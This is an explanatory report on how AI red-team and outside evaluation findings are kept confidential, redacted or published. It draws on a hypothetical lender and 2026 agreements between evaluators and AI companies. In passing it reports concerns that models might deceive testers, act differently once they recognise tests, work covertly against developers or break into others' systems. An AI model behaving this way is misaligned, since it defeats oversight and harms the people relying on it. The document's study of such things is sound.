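Testers who get a system to reveal personal data will have that data in their logs. The logs may also contain a supplier's confidential documents, which the company that hired the testers has no right to publish. These are strong reasons to withhold raw evidence, but they rarely justify withholding the conclusions. For example, a lender could report that its assistant revealed another applicant's bank statement and leave the statement itself out of the report.

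The lender has less reason than most to rely on this argument, because its applicants are fictitious. But its case officers are real, and only six took part in the staff session, so their colleagues might work out who had approved most of the manipulated files even if the report omitted names. A total for the whole group is safer to publish than individual results.

Some evidence is dangerous to share with anyone. FLARE-AI, for instance, doesn't accept reports of child sexual abuse material through its ordinary form and directs people to the appropriate authorities, because even submitting proof of such a flaw may be illegal.

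### Evidence for lawsuits

A technical report can show that a company knew about a weakness before it caused harm. If claimants can obtain such reports, companies may commission fewer tests or ask for vaguer reports. But someone harmed by a known flaw may need this evidence, and a company that fixed its flaws promptly could use the report in its own defence.

US courts don't automatically protect a security report from disclosure just because a lawyer commissioned it. Each side in a lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from the other, but the "work product" rule generally protects documents prepared in anticipation of litigation. The usual example is a 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, though it concerned an investigation after a data breach, not a red-team exercise.

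Capital One, an American bank, had been under contract with the security firm Mandiant since 2015. A work order from January 2019 covered Mandiant's response to future security incidents. When the bank confirmed a breach that July, it hired a law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, and the three signed a new agreement. Mandiant would provide the same services on the same payment terms, but under the law firm's direction. Mandiant delivered its report to the lawyers in September, and it later went to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

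The court asked two questions:

1. Was litigation a real likelihood, and not merely a possibility, when Mandiant wrote the report?
2. Would Mandiant have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation?

Capital One had to show that the report qualified for protection from disclosure. The court accepted that customers were very likely to sue after a breach, but found that the bank had not shown it commissioned the report because of that risk. The services in the old and new agreements were identical, and the bank had classed the original retainer as a "business critical" expense. The court ordered it to give the report to the claimants.

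The judge compared the case with four earlier ones:

| Company | Was the report protected? | Circumstances the court noted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premera | No | Mandiant was already reviewing the company's systems, and only its supervisor changed |
| Dominion Dental | No | The descriptions of Mandiant's work before and after the breach were almost identical |
| Experian | Yes | Mandiant's earlier work was separate from its work on the breach |
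| Target | Yes | A separate, unprotected investigation examined how the breach had happened |

In a US federal lawsuit, the lender's yearly red-team report would probably be harder to protect from disclosure than Capital One's, because the lender commissions the exercise to improve its systems, whether or not anyone is likely to sue. Sending the report through a law firm would not change that purpose. If an applicant later threatened to sue, the lender's lawyers could commission a separate investigation. That investigation might qualify for protection, but it would not make the yearly report confidential.

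A law-firm comment published by JD Supra raises the concern that the ruling gives companies conflicting incentives, because hiring an investigator in advance can weaken a later claim to confidentiality. When Capital One made a similar argument, the court replied that companies could use different investigators, teams or scopes of work for litigation. Large companies can afford two investigations more easily than small ones.

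A worse problem for red-teaming is that a company wanting to protect a report has a reason to keep it from the engineers who need it. In the Experian case, the court reasoned that the company would have given the full report to its internal team if the report had mainly been for fixing the problem. Withholding the full version may be tolerable for a lawyer's analysis of a past breach, but it would defeat the purpose of a red-team report.

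Other US courts don't have to follow the ruling, and European courts apply different rules. Capital One had to give the report to the claimants, but a protective order restricts what they can do with it, so the report didn't become public.

### Speaking freely

People may admit more in private. A case officer might tell the testers that nobody reads the original documents on a Friday afternoon, but probably would not say so in a public report. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming should encourage openness about mistakes and bad assumptions without blaming individuals. Staff are more likely to be open if they trust the testers not to identify them.

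This argument justifies protecting the people who speak, but not necessarily the company. The testers could report, without naming their sources, that officers often skip the documents. Confidentiality can also make testers less candid, since they may find it easier to soften a conclusion the client dislikes if they know that nobody outside the company will read it. Both effects are hard to measure, so a company should not treat the need for candour as a reason to withhold a whole report.

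### Article 78 of the AI Act

The AI Act's confidentiality article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain in that work confidential. This protects trade secrets and source code in particular, but also inspections, legal proceedings, national security and classified information. EU law does not require companies to keep their own test results secret, so the lender could still publish its own red-team report, subject to its contracts and other laws.

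The article also allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documentation must stay on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it.

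Authorities can still warn the public and each other when findings are confidential. If a regulator learned that letters could manipulate AI loan assistants, it could warn other lenders without publishing the attack or naming the lender that reported it. Trade secret protection also has exceptions, including one in EU law for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the purpose of these confidentiality rules is to let national and EU authorities work together in a trustful and constructive way. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in the Act's rules for general-purpose models, where a small audience receives sensitive information in confidence and the public gets a summary of the training content.

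According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 78 has applied since August 2025, more than two years before the first duties for high-risk systems take effect. Authorities will therefore already be required to protect the lender's documents when they start checking its scoring software.

### Public-records laws

Companies sometimes fear that anything they give to an official will become public, because many countries have laws that let people request government records. These laws usually exempt confidential business information. The US Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government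 has promised to do the same. An agency must still release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

The EU's Regulation 1049/2001 covers requests for documents from the Commission and other EU institutions. It protects commercial interests and the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. National regulators follow their own countries' laws, so the lender would have to check the rules where it operates.

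Some AI laws go further and exempt whole categories of documents from disclosure. Under California's frontier AI law, the state's public-records act does not cover companies' reports of critical safety incidents or their assessments of risks from internal use. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports. A blanket exemption gives companies more certainty, but it also covers passages that would be harmless to release. Under such an exemption, nobody has to weigh the public's interest in a particular document against the risk of publishing it.

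### What a company can reasonably keep from a regulator

The case for secrecy is much weaker when the reader is a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality.

| Reason for secrecy | How far it applies to a regulator |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers could use the report | Only to the risk of a leak, which inspectors can reduce by reading it at the company |
| It contains trade secrets | Hardly at all, because the regulator is not a competitor |
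| It contains personal data | To names and raw records that the regulator doesn't need |
| It could be evidence in a lawsuit | To some extent, because the regulator may impose penalties and a court may treat sharing as a sign of a business purpose |
| People speak more freely in private | To some extent, because staff may fear the regulator more than the public |

The two reasons that apply "to some extent" should be applied with care. A company's wish to avoid a penalty doesn't make its system safer, and a regulator needs to know about serious weaknesses even if they are embarrassing. The Capital One ruling is also weak grounds for withholding a report from a regulator, because the court treated the sharing only as evidence of why the bank had wanted the report and did not decide whether sharing would have ended an existing protection.

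The concern that staff will be less candid is more reasonable, but an authority can limit who reads the details. In threat-led penetration tests of banks, the technical report goes to test managers rather than the bank's supervisor, so staff can speak to the testers without expecting every remark to reach the supervisor.

Regulators also need more than a summary to check what companies tell them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as trusting frontier developers to manage and disclose their risks while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. An official can't verify a success rate without knowing how many attacks the testers tried and what counted as a success.

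The European Commission's *Article 74* makes market surveillance authorities responsible for enforcing the rules on high-risk systems. Under *Article 77*, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask such an authority to organise a test if a system's documentation doesn't show whether the law has been broken. An equality body could use this power to investigate the discrimination that the lender left out of its red-team exercise. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 would cover any information the body obtained, so a rejected applicant might benefit from the investigation without seeing the results.

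However, a regulator can't ask for a report it doesn't know about. The lender's exercise is voluntary, so officials may have no reason to ask for the findings unless the lender mentions the exercise in its documentation or publishes a summary.

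## How independent the testers are and who controls what they publish

The hypothetical lender's four testers count as an external red team because none of them works for the lender. But the lender chose them, pays them, decides whether to invite them back and writes the only public account of their work. Independence has several parts, and readers can check each one if the lender and testers publish their terms.

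| Part | What a reader can ask | The lender's exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Who chose the testers, and who could replace them next year? | The lender, in both cases |
| Payment | Who pays, and does the fee depend on the result? | The lender pays a fixed fee |
| Access | Who decides what the testers may see? | The lender for its own systems, the supplier for the language model |
| Publication | Who may edit, delay or block the report? | The lender, which writes the public summary itself |
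| Exit | Who may end the arrangement, and would outsiders find out? | Either side, and outsiders would not |

A tester who takes no money from a company may still need its permission to publish. Testers who are paid well may also have contracts that guarantee publication. The best-documented terms are those between frontier AI developers and outside evaluators. Much of that work consists of reviews of companies' own risk reports, tests of what a model can do, and embedded assessments rather than red-teaming, but a red team has to settle the same questions about access and publication.

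### What the two sides want from outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier AI developers, says third-party assessment can serve three purposes: confirming a developer's results, making them more robust by applying an independent method, or supplementing the developer's expertise.

Independence matters more for some of these purposes than for others. People the lender hires to read letters in a language its own staff don't know are useful even if the lender publishes nothing about their work. But if it hires testers to confirm that its filter works, the public has to believe they were free to report a failure. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. Letting testers choose their methods serves the second purpose, but it doesn't help readers much if the developer controls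 which results are published.

The Forum's report describes what its members do "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to those members. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that do such evaluations, instead asks for minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency. Each body represents one side of the negotiation, so actual agreements are better evidence of what evaluators can get.

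### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, shows in unusual detail how such an agreement works. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without human knowledge or permission. The exercise covered whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically. It had four steps:

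1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose, and could have others removed or made anonymous.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date.

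The companies had no right to approve the public text. METR sent them the draft for notice, although it made small corrections and added some information in response to comments. METR calls this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

METR therefore decided its own conclusions, but the companies decided whether it could publish many of the facts. Under the same terms, the lender's testers could publish their opinion that the document assistant was unsafe for large loans, but the lender could stop them from revealing that new attacks still succeeded 23% of the time. Readers would then have little means of checking the testers' honest opinion.

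#### The right to leave silently

Any company could also withdraw, for any reason, before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. If six companies joined such an exercise and two left after reading unflattering private reports, the public report would name only the other four, and readers would not know that anyone had left. There is no sign that this happened in METR's pilot, but readers cannot rule it out.

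A right to leave also gives a company influence even if it never leaves, because an evaluator that insists on publishing an embarrassing fact may lose the company's participation and everything else it has learned there. But METR was asking competitors to join a process with no established template, and some might have refused if they couldn't leave. The lender's testers have less need to offer a right to leave, because the lender has already agreed to the exercise and is paying for it.

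#### Redactions and judgement calls

The report opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. This statement is more useful than none, but METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it describes as subjective. Some supporting details are therefore missing without a note.

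A detail that doesn't affect METR's conclusion could still matter to someone with another question. For example, a regulator might want to know which company had the weakest procedures, but METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

METR also admits that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. A less dependent evaluator might have included some of these claims, since METR lists the omissions among the effects of its relationships, although an editor might cut such claims from any report.

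METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Its candour is a reason to trust its account of the process, but readers still can't tell how much the relationships changed the report, and METR itself may find that hard to judge.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic writes these reports and METR comments on them. METR often sees more than the public does, so its reviews show what public readers can miss.

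For the first of these reviews, which concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the cuts weakened the argument. METR (2026) also read an unredacted version of the later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

#### A survey of 16 employees

Evidence that a company only summarises is harder to question than a redacted passage, because readers can at least see a redaction. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows this problem. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was an internal survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

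The public report stated that none of the 16 people surveyed believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers other than "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic followed up with those five and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

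METR also received the wording of the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "below 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Anthropic told employees in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, which METR thought could have influenced some replies.

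METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had produced no sign that the model could automate research in an important field. An outsider without access to the survey could have reached the same overall conclusion but would not have known about the miscounted answer.

#### A veto that Anthropic did not use

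Anthropic could have vetoed this review but allowed its publication without redactions, which shows that a company with a veto may accept criticism. But readers can't tell from published reviews how often companies block others. Anthropic reduced that problem by letting METR say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have asked why if it had never appeared. The silent exit in the *Frontier Risk Report* gave them no such clue.

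Anthropic also had time to respond before publication. METR sent it a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two final versions on April 27. One version assessed the report as it stood, and the other accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both in May and recommended that readers use the first. Publishing both is sensible because it lets a company correct a mistake while keeping the mistake on record.

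#### The August report and most of the missing evidence

In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

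The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out its uncertainty. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

That review was part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

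METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. METR had the right to report that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

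This is better than an unexplained gap, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why this is a problem. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor can simply confirm, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Critics therefore need to see the evidence to argue about what it means. This objection is weaker for the lender, because another tester can usually repeat an attack and count how often it works.

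### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, October 13, 2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

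The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both measures have drawbacks. A researcher may be less willing to criticise a project if a colleague is listening. A ban on working at two companies protects secrets, but a small evaluator would need a separate team for each company, and few people have the necessary skills.

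A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be the same information needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's redactions in November were an example. An evaluator asked to judge how quickly models are improving needs the same facts that a competitor could use to improve its own models.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

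Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms until those firms had learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

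The companies' replies describe more freedom than METR had a few months earlier. Anthropic held a veto over METR's review of the February report. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. The companies may have changed their terms since then, but their replies don't reliably show what terms applied to the older reports.

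Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, one of which involved an unsuccessful attempt to reach its internal data. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. Keeping confidential material on the developer's premises reduces this risk without giving the developer any say over the evaluators' conclusions.

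### Anthropic's terms in October

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the team's reports. It can't veto them, as Boero (2026) also notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

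Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with deep access can study that information and publish their reasons and conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise if the redactions are narrow. The acceleration assessment was published three weeks after the announcement without most of its best evidence, so "narrow" redactions don't guarantee that readers will see most of the evidence.

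Anthropic gives some evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than these terms allow. A reader told only that "independent evaluators" examined a model therefore needs to know which ones.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke, and that METR's staff is too small for the job. Anthropic compares its resident evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank can't send its examiners away. Public terms make it more embarrassing for Anthropic to end METR's access, but METR would still have to leave if it did.

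### OpenAI's terms in November

OpenAI had already given outsiders access for a shorter exercise, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators could not query the model involved, so they couldn't test an explanation of its behaviour by running it again. OpenAI could not redact the agreed description of scope and terms, so the investigators could at least publish the conditions they had worked under.

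OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced longer projects with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is examining whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It will set its own priorities within that run.
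- Transluce agreed to six weeks on site, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, to review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its protocols also provide for "cool off periods", dispute resolution and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

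#### What Apollo may publish

Apollo's terms are the most specific. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It plans two public reports, each listing the questions it could not assess.

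Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Under this rule, the lender's testers could publish a case officer's remark about skipping the original documents only if the lender confirmed it or the system's logs showed that officers hadn't opened the files. Otherwise they could say only that the lender had declined to confirm something they had heard from staff. The rule guards against publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives a company some control over whether testers can publish information that only its employees know.

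#### Objections to the scope

OpenAI gives assessors access to particular models, source code, data and staff according to what each evaluation needs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised broader access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

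An employee can follow an unexpected clue into another project, but an assessor with a fixed scope may have to ask permission first, which reveals the assessor's suspicions to the company. METR's freedom to set priorities within one training run doesn't help if the important evidence is in another.

By early December, Apollo was saying publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, the limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" rights. The public complaint suggests that these rights work. It gives readers a reason to be careful with any reassuring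 result from the pilot, but it does not give Apollo the missing access.

The agreements reached during 2026 gave the companies different kinds of control:

| Exercise | The company's control over publication | What the outsiders could tell readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report (May) | Redactions and a general veto | That a review was under way, and whether Anthropic redacted anything |
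| *Frontier Risk Report* (May) | Approval of non-public facts, with a silent exit before giving it | Which redactions METR considered highly relevant |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Approval of the whole account | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic (November) | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
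| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI (from November) | Redaction of confidential information, and confirmation of what employees say | How redactions and refusals affect the conclusions |

The terms improved over the year, but not steadily. METR kept control of its text in May but needed OpenAI's approval in June, so readers can't tell from an evaluator's name alone how free the evaluator was to publish.

### Payment and other ties

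Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, does not fit this description well. Anthropic chose Faculty, which Stan describes as the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026. Anthropic is paying for the work and conceded in its announcement that such evaluation should not be arranged this way.

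A firm that wants another contract from the company it tests has a reason to soften its criticism. A large consultancy may not need the fee from one evaluation, but it may hope to sell the same client other services. Payment alone doesn't make a finding false. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and the lender's red team would also need to be paid.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on companies for free access to their models. Its website lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, on those companies' models. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that METR could test without the developers' permission. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could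 still test their public models but would lose access to unreleased models and confidential data.

Personal relationships can also affect testers' independence. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude METR from assessing Anthropic. The comparison is fair, but few people understand frontier models, and strict rules would exclude many of them. Disclosure at least lets readers take the ties into account.

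Goodfire has a different possible conflict. Its main audience is the staff of the company it assesses, and Mowshowitz thinks the project looks much like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is evidence that Goodfire values its independence, though it is awkward for an assessor to criticise a company that might buy it.

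Under a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, frontier developers would pay into a common fund for independent assessments. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first contributors. Evaluators would no longer depend on a fee from the company they were assessing. However, the industry would still supply all the money, so someone outside it would need to choose the evaluators. The fund also wouldn't give evaluators a right to enter a company or to publish what they found there.

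The lender is too small to need a common fund, but it could make its testers more independent through an ordinary contract. It could hire them for three years, so that they wouldn't lose the next exercise over an unwelcome report, and let board members who don't run the lending business choose them. It could also give them the right to add a short statement to the public summary, where they could have mentioned the new attacks that the lender's version left out.

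## What a reader can infer from an executive summary

Suppose a loan applicant reads the lender's public summary, which describes a four-week test, one issue in document handling and a prompt response. Assurance is justified confidence that rests on someone else's evidence. To get it from this summary, the applicant has to accept five premises:

1. The test could have found serious flaws.
2. The summary reports the findings faithfully.
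3. The lender fixed the flaws that the testers reported.
4. The system has not changed since the test in any way that matters.
5. The reader can interpret the result and act on it.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be 59% (0.9^5). The real figure could be higher, because a lender that hires good testers is probably also more likely to fix what they find. If any premise is false, the summary is a poor reason to think the system is safe, though the system may still be safe.

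### Could the test have found a serious flaw?

The mathematics is simplest when every attack fails. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

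p ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attempts in a row, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a run of 300 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, and the approximation works well for more than about 30 attempts.

A 1% success rate may still be too high. A fraudster who submits 100 applications needs only one success:

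| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to set an upper limit, not an estimate, for the frequency of side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug companies following regulators' guidance on the rule may overstate the frequency of some unobserved side effects. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The lender's summary gives the length of the test but not the number of attempts, so a reader can't apply the rule.

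#### Why adaptive attackers break the rule

The rule assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but testers' attempts are often closely related. The lender's testers tried 12 wordings on each of 20 applications. If all 240 attempts had failed, the rule would have put the success rate below 1.25%. But if success depended only on the wording, the testers would have made only 12 independent attempts, and the limit would be 22%.

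Real attackers don't choose attacks at random either. They drop what fails, refine what nearly works and copy from each other, so their chance of success rises as they go. The limit applies only to the mix of attacks the testers used, not to attacks nobody tried, such as the new ones CAISI developed.

Extrapolation works better for ordinary use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n future queries is riskier than some threshold. If a share F of queries falls at or below the threshold, that chance is 1 − F^n. The researchers took 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each and estimated the risks on 30% of them. These estimates reliably predicted the risk in the remaining 70%, which stood in for deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also forecasts how risk grows with the scale of deployment, but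 its method depends on future queries resembling past ones. That may be a reasonable assumption for honest applicants and their payslips, but it is weaker for fraudsters, who have a strong incentive to write something unusual.

#### How much a clean result can prove

Clean results can still be good evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a clean result would be from a dangerous system and from an acceptable one. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and an acceptable model to 0.5%. The dangerous model would be 7% as likely as the acceptable one to get through 520 prompts without a harmful answer, so a clean result is strong evidence. If both rates were ten times lower, it would be 77% as likely, and the same clean result would be very weak evidence. A benchmark can therefore be adequate for common harms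 but nearly useless for rare ones.

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence with fewer attempts. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the result is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the lower rates. But a campaign that would break 90% of both kinds gives no evidence either way. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real red team. Still, the example suggests that readers should care more about who attacked the system than about how many prompts they sent.

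Some models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless during testing and act differently after release. More attempts would then add little evidence because, as Kaur points out, they would all reflect the same strategy. This concern applies to the language model behind the lender's assistant, but hardly to the lender's scoring model.

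Testers may also overlook a danger entirely. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. For an attack that nobody thought to try, n is zero and the rule of three gives no limit.

### Does the summary report what the testers found?

A good test helps outsiders only if they learn the result. Suppose that 30% of systems like the lender's have a serious flaw, and that a red team finds it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. These numbers are illustrative; nobody knows the true values. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 would have a serious flaw, and the red team would find it in 180 and miss it in 120.

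The next table shows how many documents mention no serious flaw among full reports, summaries from companies that omit serious flaws half the time, and summaries from companies that always omit them.

| Systems with a clean document | Full report | Summary, half of findings omitted | Summary, all findings omitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed, and the testers missed it | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Flawed, and the company left it out | 0 | 90 | 180 |
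| No serious flaw | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Total | 820 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Share with a serious flaw | 15% | 23% | 30% |

If a reader starts with a 30% estimate that a system has a serious flaw, a full report that lists no serious flaws lowers that estimate to about 15%. An executive summary that lists none lowers it only to about 23% if companies leave half of the serious flaws found out of their summaries. If companies always leave them out, every summary lists none and the estimate stays at 30%.

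The general formula needs three quantities: the prior chance of a flaw (π), the chance that the test finds it (d) and the chance that the summary reports it (r).

Chance of a flaw after a clean summary = π(1 − dr) / (1 − πdr)

Detection and reporting appear only as the product dr, so weak reporting can offset the benefit of a better test. If a better team found 90% of serious flaws but the company left half of those out of the summary, a clean summary would leave a 19% chance of a serious flaw, compared with 15% for the weaker test with full reporting. Letting the testers check the summary may therefore do more to reassure outsiders than hiring a more expensive team.

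The calculation doesn't depend on companies lying, which they may seldom do because a false statement can lead to a lawsuit. The lender's summary contains no lies, but it leaves out the attacks that still work. Companies can also remove evidence through redactions or approval rights.

Companies do sometimes report embarrassing facts. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems. He adds that people outside those laboratories had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. These disclosures show that r is above zero for some companies, but readers can't estimate r without knowing how many incidents went unreported.

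### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

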